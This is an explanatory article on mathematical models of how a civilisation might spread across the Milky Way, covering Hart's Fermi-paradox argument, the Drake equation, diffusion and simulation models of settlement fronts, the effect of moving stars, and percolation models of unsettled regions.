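# How civilisations might spread, level off and decline across a galaxy, and whether we could detect them

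## The question and the quantities the models use

Since the 1970s, astronomers and physicists have modelled how a technological civilisation might spread from star to star. A typical model starts a civilisation at one star, gives its ships a speed and a range, lets each newly settled system send out ships of its own, and counts the occupied systems over thousands or millions of years. Some models also let settlements die, where a settlement is a star system that a spacefaring civilisation occupies and can send ships on from. Nobody has observed such a civilisation, so whether the Galaxy fills, half fills or empties again in a model depends on assumptions such as how fast ships travel and how long settlements last. Most of the work responds to the old puzzle of why we see no one else, usually called the Fermi paradox.

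### Fermi's question and Fact A

The physicist Enrico Fermi raised the puzzle over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, probably in the summer of 1950. *Where Is Everybody?*, a 1985 Los Alamos report by Jones, printed letters from the three colleagues at the table. Emil Konopinski remembered the words as "But where is everybody?", Edward Teller as "Where is everybody?" and Herbert York as "Don't you ever wonder where everybody is?" York also remembered Fermi going through the probability of Earth-like planets, of life and of humans, and the likely duration of high technology, and concluding that visitors should have reached us long ago and many times over. Fermi suggested that they might not have come because interstellar flight is impossible or never worth the effort, or because technological civilisations die too soon.

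How much of the later paradox came from Fermi is disputed. Gray (2016) argues in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* that Fermi doubted only the feasibility of interstellar travel, and that Michael Hart was the first to publish the inference from "no visitors" to "no extraterrestrials", in 1975. Gray seems right about Hart, but the argument about Fermi is weaker because it relies on York's closing remarks, which York called hazy and told Jones to discount. Gray's extract from the letter also omits the sentence in which Fermi expects visits.

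Hart's version matters more for the models because it is explicit enough to test. In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) started from the observation, named Fact A, that there are "no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now". Fact A allows for past visitors, as long as none of them stayed. Hart argued that if there were intelligent beings elsewhere, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonised the Galaxy. Since they are not here, Hart concluded that they do not exist.

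Hart considered four ways this conclusion could be wrong: starflight might be infeasible, extraterrestrials might choose not to come, they might not have had time, or they might have come and gone. Hart argued that a choice not to come would have to hold for every civilisation in the Galaxy at every stage of its history, which would be hard for any sociological theory to explain. Hart also rejected lack of time as an explanation, estimating that settlers could span the Galaxy within about two million years.

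Gray lists four assumptions behind the argument, which might fail at any of them: travel between stars is feasible, the Galaxy fills quickly, Earth is among the settled worlds, and the settled state then lasts for millions or billions of years. Hart defended the first two at length. The last two got much less attention, and models in which settlements can die out have the most to add on them.

### Two observations, two explanations

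No search has found a radio transmission, an engineered structure or industrial waste heat around another star. Writers often call this the Great Silence. We know it less well than Fact A, the absence of visitors, because it concerns every place whose light reaches us and we have hardly looked. Fact A concerns only one place, which we know well, allowing for the evidence horizon (how far back a past visit would still leave traces we could recognise). *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) cites a calculation that likens the radio search so far to declaring the ocean free of dolphins after examining a small pool's worth of seawater.

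An explanation of one may not explain the other. If starflight is impossible, that explains Fact A, but a thousand civilisations could still be broadcasting from their home systems. If settlers are everywhere but use little power and never transmit, that explains the silence but not their absence from Earth. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues describe a galaxy in which many systems are settled while ours has been empty for a million years or more. Their model accounts for Fact A but leaves open why we have heard nothing from settled systems nearby. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014) raises the possibility that we could only have evolved undisturbed in a galaxy that no one had settled. Civilisations might then be common in other galaxies, and a survey of those galaxies could test the idea.

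Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, objects to treating the absence of visitors and the silence as separate problems. A visitor on Earth would be one of many possible traces of extraterrestrial activity, so the absence of visitors is a special case of the silence, and a solution ought to address the general problem. This is logically fair, and "nobody else exists" does explain both. But a settlement model calculates arrivals, and predicting signals from them requires an extra assumption about what a settlement emits and for how long. That assumption can be wrong even if the rest of the model is right.

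### Distances, speeds and power

The Milky Way is a flat disc about 100,000 light-years across and a few thousand thick. A light-year is the distance light travels in a year. The galaxy holds roughly 100 billion stars and is about 10 billion years old. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues use a density of 0.0023 stars per cubic light-year for the Sun's neighbourhood. At that density, a star's nearest neighbour is typically about four light-years away, and a ship with a range of ten light-years can reach around ten stars.

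The stars also move, with random speeds near the Sun of about 30 kilometres per second, or one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, a star travels four light-years in 40,000 years, so its neighbours keep changing over the timescales of these models. Present spacecraft are no faster, and Voyager 1, which is leaving the Solar System, travels at very roughly the same speed.

| Speed | To the next star (4 light-years) | Non-stop across the Galaxy |
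|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1, roughly 0.0001 of light speed | 40,000 years | 1 billion years |
| 0.01 of light speed, a common choice in simulations | 400 years | 10 million years |
| 0.1 of light speed, Hart's assumption | 40 years | 1 million years |
| Light | 4 years | 100,000 years |

Even the slowest crossing takes only a tenth of the Galaxy's age.

Visibility depends on power as well as distance. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilisations into three types by the energy they command. His Type I was close to the level Earth had then reached, as *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) records. Type II uses the whole output of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III that of its galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts in the figures of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies.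 II* (2014). Later authors shifted Type I to mean a civilisation that uses all the energy available on its planet, which is the sense adopted here. Carl Sagan made the scale continuous. For a power P in watts,

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

which puts the three types at 10¹⁶, 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ watts. Humanity comes out between 0.55 and 0.76, depending on the definition, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026).

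*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) points out that the scale measures only power. This makes it a poor guide to how far a civilisation has spread. If a civilisation settled every star in the Galaxy, about 100 billion systems, and used 10¹³ watts in each, about what humanity uses, its total would be 10²⁴ watts. That is K = 1.8, which is still short of Type II.

### Counting civilisations: the Drake equation

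The radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote down the standard formula for the number of civilisations in 1961:

N = R\* · f_p · n_e · f_l · f_i · f_t · L

R\* is the number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year, f_p is the fraction of those stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each star that has planets. The next three factors are the fractions of such planets on which life, then intelligence, then technology develops. L is how long the resulting civilisation lasts, and N is the number of such civilisations that exist at a given moment.

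The factors before L multiply to give a birth rate, in new civilisations per year, so N = birth rate × lifetime. *Demography of galactic technosignatures* (2020) derives this from the fact that a source is still active today only if it started within the last L years, so N is the number of births in that window. If one civilisation arises every thousand years and each lasts 50,000 years, fifty are active today. *The Impact of the Temporal Distribution of Communicating Civilizations on their Detectability* (2017) identifies this relation as Little's law from queueing theory, by which the average number of customers in a shop equals their arrival rate times their average stay.

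Prantzos (2020), in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*, reaches the same result by analogy with radioactive decay. If civilisations appear at a rate P and disappear at a rate N/L, then

dN/dt = P − N/L,

and N stops changing when it equals P × L. This is a steady state, with births balancing deaths. Whether the Galaxy is in one is doubtful. Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, note that planets have formed at different rates over the Galaxy's history, so the birth rate of civilisations has very likely varied too.

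Prantzos estimates that about one habitable planet forms every ten years around Sun-like stars, and calls the underlying planet count rather optimistic. N then cannot exceed L/10, which is a thousand civilisations if each lasts 10,000 years, and it reaches that limit only if every habitable planet produces a civilisation. The biological fractions have no known lower limit. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) carries these uncertainties through its calculation and finds it not at all unlikely that we are alone in the Galaxy. A model that begins with many civilisations therefore rests on an unproven assumption.

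N is also an average. According to *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes* (2021), the actual number of civilisations varies around N in a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events. With N = 1, there is a 37% chance that the Galaxy has no civilisations at a given time. N can also be below one. In Prantzos's example, a civilisation appears every ten million years and lasts two million, so N is 0.2 and each civilisation ends before the next appears.

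The Drake formula is awkward for settlement models because it counts only the origins of civilisations. Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Case for Technosignatures* that it assumes life stays where it arose and lasts only as long as its biosphere. If technology spreads between stars, the number of places with something to detect could exceed the Drake figure, in the most extreme case by a factor of ten billion. Prantzos handles this by counting a civilisation and all its offspring settlements as one. The number of settlements is then a separate quantity that can change over time.

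### Trajectories and the three durations

A civilisation's trajectory is the number of systems it occupies over time. While empty systems are plentiful, each settlement founds others and the number multiplies. Growth slows as ships find more of the neighbouring systems already settled. If settlements also die, the number levels off when new ones only replace those lost, and falls when there are too few to replace them. A civilisation need not go through all these stages. One that never leaves its home system occupies a single system until it dies out.

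Researchers in this field use "lifetime" for three different lengths of time. The settlement lifetime, T_s, is how long a single settlement remains able to launch ships. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues count a settlement as dead when it loses that ability, whether through extinction, exhausted resources, environmental collapse or a permanent loss of interest in settling other stars. A settlement that is "dead" only because it lost interest might still have billions of inhabitants.

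The civilisation lifetime, L, runs from a civilisation's beginning to the end of its last descendant settlement. Drake's L covered only the phase of radio communication. By that measure, humanity has so far lasted about a century.

The time during which someone elsewhere could detect the civilisation can differ from L. It can be much shorter, because societies may abandon radio or collapse and recover. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures for Earth over a thousand years and found that civilisation was technologically active for 38% to 100% of the time. It can also be longer, since artefacts may survive their makers, as the pyramids did. Detection also requires that the civilisation's light is reaching the observer now. A transmitter 50,000 light-years away would still be visible from Earth if it had shut down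 40,000 years ago, but not if it had shut down 60,000 years ago.

A civilisation can outlive its individual settlements with as few as two neighbouring systems. Settlers from the first system settle the second. After the first settlement dies, the second sends a ship back to resettle it. The simulations of Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues produced such pairs by chance, and they lasted far longer than either settlement could have alone.

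A larger example shows all three durations at once. A population of 1,000 settlements has mixed ages, and each settlement lasts 10,000 years and founds, on average, one new settlement before it dies. In a typical century, ten die and ten begin. After 10,000 years none of the original thousand is left, and after a million years about 100,000 settlements have died, yet there are still about 1,000. T_s is 10,000 years, and L is already more than a million years. If each settlement founded only 0.9 successors on average, the population would shrink by a tenth per generation and still take around 660,000 years to fall to one settlement.

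If each settlement in the balanced case transmits only for its first 200 years, and a new one begins every ten years, then multiplying rate by duration gives about twenty transmitting at any moment. A listener who picked one of the thousand systems at random would have a 2% chance of choosing a transmitter, although at least one settlement would almost always be transmitting.

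## How fast settlement could spread

Hart's argument only works if the Galaxy can be settled in much less time than it has existed. Hart assumed ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light, or 0.1c, because fusion fuel could plausibly provide that speed. Hart estimated that such a ship would set out with about nine times its own weight in hydrogen, enough to speed up at the start of the voyage and slow down at the end. Expeditions would settle the hundred nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, and those settlements would send out expeditions in turn. With no pauses between voyages, the frontier would move outward at 0.1c in every direction. After 650,000 years it would be 65,000 light-years from the Sun, far enough to take in most of the Galaxy. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double the time, so Hart used a round figure of two million years.

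In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced the settlers in the argument with machines. A self-replicating probe would use local materials to build copies of itself and send them on, so its makers would pay only for the first few, as Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) explains. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues credit Tipler with the same 650,000 years as Hart, but Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* quotes Tipler as saying "less than 300 million years" with present-day rockets. That is still only 3% of the Galaxy's age, so the argument does not depend on fast ships. Critics therefore concentrated on what happens between voyages.

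### Ship speed and front speed

The settlement front, the moving boundary between settled and unsettled regions, advances more slowly than the ships do. Ships stop, and a new settlement needs time before it can launch anything. If each hop covers a distance d at ship speed v, and the settlers then wait a time T before the next launch,

front speed = d / (d/v + T).

A hop of ten light-years at 0.1c takes 100 years. If settlers wait 400 years before the next hop, the front advances ten light-years every 500 years, or 0.02c, a fifth of the ship's speed. If they wait 10,000 years, it advances at about 0.001c, and ships ten times faster would hardly change that. Ships also take indirect routes, for which *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) describes a correction factor of one half.

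In *Galactic Civilizations* (1978), William Newman and Carl Sagan accused Hart of a "fatal confusion" between the two speeds. That is too harsh, since Hart did allow for pauses, but he gave no reason for making them as short as the voyages. Newman and Sagan pointed out that the pauses on Earth have been long. They suggested that American exploration of the solar system could count as a distant Phoenician venture, because Phoenicians settled Carthage, Carthaginians settled Iberian ports and Iberians reached America. The gaps between these steps lasted centuries or millennia, and the parent societies declined in the meantime.

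Eric Jones of Los Alamos, who later collected the letters about Fermi's lunch, had already included pauses in a simulation. It used the Monte Carlo method, which plays out many individual events using random numbers. Jones's chapter in Zuckerman's *Extraterrestrials Where Are They* describes a program that scatters possible sites about seven light-years apart and lets the population at each one grow to the site's capacity. Once a population passes a threshold, emigrants leave at a fixed yearly rate for the two nearest open sites. They travel at 0.1c and never go farther than 72 light-years.

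In runs from 1978, which Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues summarise, the front moved at 6% of the ships' speed. In a short Los Alamos note, Jones put the time to fill the Galaxy at 10 to 20 million years. The later chapter uses slower growth and emigration. Newman, though on the other side of the argument, found a formula that fits its results well:

front speed ≈ 0.7 λγ / ln(2γ/ψ)

Here λ is the average distance between neighbouring sites, γ is the yearly growth rate of a young settlement, and ψ is the share of a population that emigrates each year. The quantity ln(2γ/ψ)/γ is roughly the time a small group of arrivals needs to grow into a population that sends out its own settlers. Jones thought growth of 0.1% a year and emigration of 0.01% a year were likely, which makes this time about 3,000 years. A typical voyage takes only 70 years, so the formula can leave out the speed of the ships.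 The front moves at 0.0016c and crosses the Galaxy in 60 million years.

Jones also tried an emigration rate of one person in a hundred million per year, ten thousand times lower. The crossing time rose only to somewhat under 300 million years, because it depends on the logarithm of the emigration rate. A settlement that starts with very few people needs only a few more doublings to catch up. *Estimates of expansion time scales*, an earlier version of the work, concludes in its abstract that only extreme assumptions about growth, emigration or ship range could slow or halt an expansion.

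### Newman and Sagan's diffusion model

Newman and Sagan thought very low growth was quite likely, and they used different mathematics. They borrowed it from population biology, where it had successfully described how muskrats spread through central Europe after 1905. One part of the model is logistic growth:

∂p/∂t = γp(1 − p/p_s)

where p is the population density and p_s is the most the environment can support. A small population grows exponentially. As p approaches p_s the bracket shrinks to zero, and growth stops.

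The other part is diffusion. Newman and Sagan explained it with a drunkard who staggers from one lamppost to the next, to the left or right at random. Nobody can predict one drunkard's route, but the spread of a large crowd of them follows the diffusion equation. Its coefficient D is the square of the distance between lampposts divided by twice the time between moves. For settlers moving in three dimensions the corresponding value is D = ψλ²/6. Growth and diffusion together give

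∂p/∂t = γp(1 − p/p_s) + D ∂²p/∂x².

Ronald Fisher and, independently, Andrei Kolmogorov and two colleagues studied this equation in 1937. Fisher wanted to know how fast an advantageous gene would spread. The speed follows from the leading edge, where p is so small that the bracket is nearly 1. Suppose that the density there falls off exponentially and that the whole profile moves outwards at a constant speed v. Then p is proportional to e^(−b(x − vt)), where b measures how steeply the density drops. Substituting this into the equation gives

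bv = γ + Db², and so v = γ/b + Db.

The first term is large for a gentle slope and the second for a steep one. Their sum is smallest at b = √(γ/D), where

v = 2√(γD).

Faster waves are mathematically possible, but Kolmogorov and colleagues proved that a population with a sharp initial boundary eventually spreads at this minimum speed. Because of the square root, doubling the speed of the front requires four times the growth rate or four times the emigration.

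Ordinary diffusion has a defect when it comes to settlers. The leading edge thins out but never ends, so a trace of population appears at every distance immediately. A nearly empty outpost also sends away the same share of its people as a crowded world. Newman and Sagan therefore made the coefficient rise with density:

D(p) = D(p/p_s)^N

For N above zero, the front has a definite edge with nobody beyond it. The speed is still proportional to √(γD), but the multiplier falls from 2 to about 0.70 for N = 1 and 0.45 for N = 2. The computed profiles for N = 1 led Newman and Sagan to an exact solution, with a multiplier of 1/√2.

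They had to choose rates to get a speed in kilometres per second. For emigration, they imagined a planet as populous as Earth launching one space habitat with 10,000 people every century, and thought even that would be very difficult. That is very roughly one person in a hundred million each year. They combined this with population growth of 0.01% a year and habitable systems about ten light-years apart. The resulting front moves at 1.2 kilometres per second, or 0.000004c, which is slower than Voyager 1.

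Newman and Sagan then asked how long a civilisation would have to last for its front to reach Earth. They assumed that one new civilisation arises every ten years. A longer lifetime L gives a front more time to travel and also shortens the distance to the nearest civilisation, because more civilisations exist at once. A front can just reach us when L is about 3 × 10⁷ years. The Galaxy would then have some three million independent civilisations, with the nearest roughly 140 light-years away.

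That birth rate is the highest that Prantzos's planet count allows, but the minimum lifetime is not very sensitive to it. If civilisations arose ten thousand times less often, the minimum lifetime would rise only tenfold.

With zero population growth, the growth term drops out of the equation, and a fixed number of people spread ever more thinly and emigrate less as they do. For N = 2, the radius of the settled region grows as the eighth root of time, so it takes 256 times as long to go twice as far. A civilisation would have to last at least 1.3 × 10¹⁰ years to reach Earth, which is close to the age of the universe.

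### Why the two models disagree

Newman and Sagan thought the difference from Jones's results lay in where the settlers came from. In their own model nearly all emigrants leave from worlds at the edge. In Jones's, they argued, every full world keeps sending people out, so the front should keep accelerating. But the wave speeds in Jones's chapter are steady. Putting both sets of rates into both formulas, with systems ten light-years apart, gives a better idea of the disagreement:

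| Rates | Crossing time, diffusion model | Crossing time, Jones's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Jones: growth 0.1% a year, emigration 0.01% a year | 80 million years | 40 million years |
| Newman and Sagan: growth 0.01% a year, emigration one in 100 million a year | 26 billion years | 1.4 billion years |

With Jones's rates the models agree to within a factor of two, so most of the dispute is about the rates. With Newman and Sagan's rates the models differ by a factor of almost twenty. Jones had a strong objection to using a diffusion equation at these rates, because it is valid only if the density changes little over a single step. At such a low emigration rate, the modelled population drops from its maximum to zero over about a hundredth of the distance between neighbouring systems, where there is nowhere to live. Simulating individual settlements avoids this problem, and even the low rates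 then give a crossing time well below the Galaxy's age.

Both sides appealed to human history for their rates. They cited the same 1974 article by Ansley Coale, from which Newman and Sagan took population growth of 0.06% a year for the centuries before 1750, while Jones took more than 0.1% a year since the beginning of agriculture. That difference is minor compared with their disagreement over emigration. About three Europeans in 10,000 left for North America each year in the eighteenth century, and Irish emigration reached one in a hundred a year in the nineteenth, so Jones called Newman and Sagan's rate of one in a hundred million a gross underestimate. Newman and Sagan knew the eighteenth-century figure but thought emigration by starship at that rate would be prohibitively expensive, given that a habitat for 10,000 people near Earth would cost over $100 billion by optimistic estimates.

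Jones partly conceded the point about cost, and suspected that emigration would be very low or zero if a passage took more than a few person-years of labour. We can't settle this from history, because the price of an Atlantic crossing in 1850 is little guide to the price of a voyage between stars.

### Does overcrowding drive settlement?

Newman and Sagan defended their low growth rate with an argument from the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner. A population that grows by a fixed percentage each year eventually outgrows the volume inside a front moving at constant speed, which increases only as the cube of time. To keep the density from rising, a settled sphere of radius r has to expand at γr/3, where γ is the population growth rate. At 2% growth, about the world's rate in the 1970s, the front would need to move at the speed of light once its radius reached 150 light-years, after roughly 500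 years. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) repeats the calculation with the lower growth rates of recent years and finds that this limit would arrive between the years 2900 and 3400. If growth stops altogether, the limit never arrives. Newman and Sagan concluded that any society that lasts must have learned to keep its growth very low.

By the same arithmetic, overcrowding seems a poor reason to settle other stars, because ships could never carry people away fast enough to help. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also attribute this objection to von Hoerner. They add, citing earlier work by Wright and others, that overcrowding probably does not explain most human migrations on Earth either.

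Newman and Sagan had anticipated the criticism. In their model the flow of emigrants depends on the difference in density between neighbouring places as well as on the density itself:

flow = −D(p/p_s)^N ∂p/∂x

If every world in a region is equally full, hardly anyone moves, however crowded the worlds are. The model requires only that populous worlds next to empty ones tend to launch more ships, whether or not emigration relieves crowding. A large population might launch more because it has the resources to.

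This is a good answer for the diffusion term, but it does not justify the low value of γ. In the logistic equation, γ is the growth rate of a population with plenty of room, and we can infer little from restraint on full planets about how a few thousand people would grow in number with a new planet to themselves. Newman and Sagan's best evidence is the generation ship, whose passengers would have to keep their numbers constant for many generations before anyone landed. Jones replied that slow growth could explain why no technological civilisation has reached us only if all of them grew this slowly.

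### A front among moving stars

A front at 1.2 kilometres per second has another problem, because stars move at about 30 kilometres per second. Settled stars would carry their settlements past the front into unsettled space. Almost every model before 2019 treated the stars as stationary. This matters little when the front is fast, but it undermines any finding that settlement spreads slowly or stalls.

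Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues included the motion of stars in their model but not population. Each settlement can launch a ship every T_p years (the launch period) towards the unsettled system it can reach soonest. Ships travel at speed v_p over a distance of at most d (the ship range). Only a fraction f of star systems can be settled, and this calculation assumes that settlements last for ever. A short series of formulas gives the speed of the settlement front.

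The first is a measure of how many targets there are, where ρ is the density of stars:

η = fρd³

The average number of settleable systems within range is about four times η. Most are no use for advancing the front, since they lie in the wrong direction or already have settlers. The model counts a quarter of them as useful, a value that Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues chose because it agreed reasonably well with their simulations. The probability that a settlement has at least one useful target is then

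D₁ = 1 − e^(−πη/3).

A settlement without one has to wait until the motion of the stars, at average speed v_s, brings a settleable system within range. As a star moves it sweeps out a tube of radius d, and the average time before another settleable system enters the tube is

T_c = 1 / (πd²fρv_s).

The launch time T_l, the average wait before a settlement can send a ship to another settleable system, combines the two cases:

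T_l = D₁T_p + (1 − D₁)T_c

The speed at which settlement advances by ship is distance over time, as in the simple formula for a single hop, but averaged over destinations scattered at random within range. If τ is the launch time divided by the duration of a full-range voyage, d/v_p, the average is

v_hop = v_p [1 − (3/2)τ + 3τ² + 3τ³ ln(τ/(1 + τ))].

Finally, the motion of stars can spread settlement, with the fastest stars carrying it furthest ahead. The front moves at v_hop or kv_s, whichever is larger. The factor k, which is between 2 and 3.5, accounts for the fastest stars moving faster than average.

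If ships have a range of ten light-years and travel at 0.01c, the launch period is 100 years, stars are as dense as they are near the Sun, and every system is settleable, then η is 2.3 and 91% of settlements have a useful target straight away. The other 9% wait 13,800 years on average, and these waits account for most of the mean launch time of about 1,340 years. A typical hop covers 7.5 light-years in 750 years, so, including the launch time, the front advances 7.5 light-years about every 2,090 years. The exact average gives a speed of 0.0035c, and the front crosses the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years in about 28 million years.

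Changing one input at a time in the formula gives the following results:

| Change from the example | Front speed | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0035c | 28 million years |
| Launch period of 1,000 years | 0.0025c | 39 million years |
| Ships at 0.1c | 0.0053c | 19 million years |
| Range of 20 light-years | 0.0093c | 11 million years |
| One system in ten settleable | 0.0003c | 300 million years |

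Doubling the range of ships speeds up settlement more than making them ten times faster. Ships with a longer range almost always have a target within reach, but a faster ship still has to wait when there is none.

With f = 0.1, η falls to 0.23 and only 21% of settlements have a useful target. The rest wait 138,000 years on average. Ships alone would advance the front at about 20 kilometres per second, which is slower than the stars move. The fastest stars, at around 100 kilometres per second, would instead carry settlement across the Galaxy in about 300 million years.

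Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues checked the formula against simulations with 10,000 settleable systems in a box that moved with the front. They varied the density of settleable systems from 0.04 to 4 times the density of stars near the Sun. The formula reproduced most of the behaviour, including the shift from ships to stellar motion as the main driver of the spread when targets became scarce. In the sparse runs, a fast star would move ahead of the front and its inhabitants would settle the systems it passed, leaving a cone of settlements behind it.

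### Why moving stars limit the crossing time

If the stars stood still, a shortage of targets could stop a settlement front completely. Below a critical density of targets, related to the percolation threshold, each settlement would belong to an isolated group with no other system in range. Jones's simulated expansions died out similarly when ship range was close to the distance between sites. But stars move, which breaks up these groups and eventually brings another system within reach of an isolated settlement.

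The largest crossing time in the model is therefore the width of the Galaxy divided by the speed of the fastest stars, 100,000 light-years at 100 kilometres per second, or 300 million years. It does not depend on ship speed, range or settleable fraction. "A fast-moving star is as good as a spaceship," Carroll-Nellenback says in *A Fast-Moving Star Could be as Good as a Spaceship* (Cooper, 2021). Jones had made a similar estimate for settlers living on comets between the stars. He divided the Galaxy's radius by the comets' random speed of 30 kilometres per second and also got 300 million years.

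This is an order-of-magnitude figure. Real stars orbit the centre of the Galaxy, so none would carry a settlement straight from one side to the other, and settlers would have to change stars many times. Settlements must also survive until the next encounter, and in the model they never die out. Centauri Dreams reports a more cautious figure from a textbook by Jason Wright, in which a front of probes at Voyager-like speeds takes two billion years, still less than half the age of the Earth.

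A settlement front can cross the Galaxy and leave many systems empty, so Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also estimated how long the Galaxy would take to fill. Growing from one settled system to 100 billion takes about 36 doublings, which fit within ten billion years unless each takes more than 270 million years. With a ship range of ten light-years, a settled system would encounter settleable ones less than once every 270 million years only if fewer than about one system in 20,000 were settleable.

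*Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022) considers how far a civilisation could shorten its voyages by waiting for other stars to pass close by. It allows two billion years for the whole expansion, half for travelling and half for waiting. Settling 100 billion systems would take at least 35 waves, so each wave could travel for nearly 30 million years.

### Galactic rotation and the dense centre

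The 2019 simulations followed a small box of stars with uniform density and no rotation. In 2021 Wright, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simulated settlement across a whole rotating galaxy, again with slow ships. Settlement still spread through the galaxy, fastest in the crowded centre. The researchers concluded that searches for technology in other galaxies should favour their centres.

Rotation helps because the inner parts of a galaxy complete an orbit sooner than the outer parts. The Sun takes roughly 230 million years to orbit the galaxy. Stars at different distances from the centre move at similar speeds, so a star 1,000 light-years closer in than the Sun pulls about 6,000 light-years ahead in that time. A compact group of settlements therefore stretches into a long arc, and its members keep passing near new stars. The 2019 paper had predicted that this shearing would speed up settlement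 by slow ships.

Settlement can spread faster near the galactic centre because the stars are closer together. The front-speed formula uses only the product of star density and the fraction of systems that are settleable. A region with ten times the Sun's local density and one settleable system in ten therefore has as many settleable systems in a given volume as our own neighbourhood would if every system were settleable. If the stars have the same random speeds, the 300-million-year case then becomes the 28-million-year case. A front that has moved inwards at the speed of the stars can start to advance by ship, at about ten times that speed.

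*The Search for Technosignatures* suggests that some civilisations might gather at the galaxy's centre instead of spreading across the whole galaxy, because the closely packed stars and central black hole there would offer far more energy than the outer disc.

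## What leaves regions unsettled

In the model behind the front-speed formula, every settlement sends out a ship whenever it has a target. If some settlements never send any, they block the way to the systems beyond them, and enough of them could cut off part of the Galaxy or end the expansion. Percolation theory, which began as the study of how liquids seep through porous materials, gives the conditions under which this happens.

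### Percolation by hand

The grid below shows 25 star systems, with a civilisation's home at C3. Ships can reach only the next system up, down, left or right. Each of the other squares shows a die roll, which decides whether a settlement there would expand. A settlement with a low roll expands to all its neighbours, and one with a high roll never launches a ship.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
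| **1** | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **2** | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| **3** | 2 | 5 | home | 3 | 1 |
| **4** | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| **5** | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

If only a 1 or a 2 counts as low, a third of settlements expand. Settlers from the home system occupy C2, B3, D3 and C4. Of these, only C4 expands, to B4, D4 and C5, and none of those three expands further. The expansion ends with eight settled systems.

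If a 3 also counts as low, D3 expands, ships continue from there to the right-hand edge, and the total rises to 15. If a 4 counts as well, settlers reach 23 of the 25 systems and miss only A1 and B2. B2 rolled a 1 and would have expanded, but all four of its neighbours stop, so no settlers reach it. Two of those neighbours also block the way to A1, in the corner.

On an infinite grid of this kind, the percolation threshold is a probability of about 0.59. Every expansion eventually stops if the probability is below this threshold, while above it an expansion can continue for ever, although bad luck near the start may still stop it.

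A rough calculation shows why a threshold exists. On a three-dimensional cubic grid, each system has six neighbours. The founders of an expanding settlement came from one of them, so it has at most five left to settle. If fewer than one in five new settlements expand in turn, each generation of expanding settlements is smaller on average than the one before, and the expansion dies out. The true threshold is higher, about 0.312, because neighbouring settlements compete for the same empty systems.

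### Landis's model

*The Fermi Paradox* (Landis, 1998) applies this mathematics to the Galaxy. It assumes that ships have a maximum range, and that each settlement soon develops its own culture because messages between stars take so long. Each culture has a probability P of being one that expands. Whether a culture expands never changes, and nobody settles the same system twice.

Landis estimated the number of neighbours from a star catalogue. The catalogue listed five single, roughly Sun-like stars within 30 light-years, according to *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (Cartin, 2014). This is close to a cubic grid, where each point has six neighbours. Landis set P at one third.

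If P is below the threshold, each civilisation fills a limited region whose outermost settlements have all stopped expanding. Near the threshold, both settled and empty regions can be arbitrarily large. Above it, settlement extends without limit but leaves small empty regions, each enclosed by settlements that have stopped expanding. Earth could be in one of these empty regions or beyond the edge of a settled region that stopped growing.

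Landis's model partly answers Hart's objection that every civilisation would have to choose not to come. In the model, some settlements of every civilisation expand, but settlements that don't expand happen to block their way. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) counts the model's limited reliance on speculation about alien motives among its main strengths. But the model works only if civilisations are rare enough that their separate regions don't together cover the Galaxy. Wiley suggests that at high values of P, two civilisations might be enough to fill it.

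The results also depend heavily on P, and Landis's value is barely above the threshold. On a cubic grid, a system is certain to stay empty if all six of its neighbours are of the kind that stops. The probability of that is (1 − P)⁶, which is 9% when P is one third, 1.6% when it is one half and 0.006% when it is 0.8.

Ship range matters even more. Doubling it would put about 48 systems within reach instead of six, and even with P at one third, the chance that all 48 stop is less than one in 200 million. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) objects to Landis's model on similar grounds. Probes that can travel 100 light-years would have about 10,000 stars within reach at the density near the Sun, so the connected network would almost certainly span most of the Galaxy. Settlements in contact with each other would also notice unexplored regions and send more probes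 there. One interested neighbour would be enough, even if, as Landis could reply, settlements with independent cultures might not cooperate.

### Other grids

*Spatial dispersion of interstellar civilizations* (Hair and Hedman, 2012) lets ships also travel along the diagonals of a cubic grid, so each system has up to 26 neighbours. Every settlement has some probability of founding another at each 1,000-year step, whereas Landis made each settlement's choice permanent.

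Centauri Dreams reports that in Hair and Hedman's simulations, which covered 250,000 years with ships travelling at 1% of the speed of light, settlers spread about 500 light-years. At that rate they would cross the Galaxy in 50 million years. Gaps opened behind the front, but most of the large ones filled in later. The widest gap Hair and Hedman found was about 30 light-years across.

The repeated chances probably account for much of the difference from Landis's results. A settlement with a 1% chance per step of settling a particular neighbour has a 92% chance of doing so within 250 steps.

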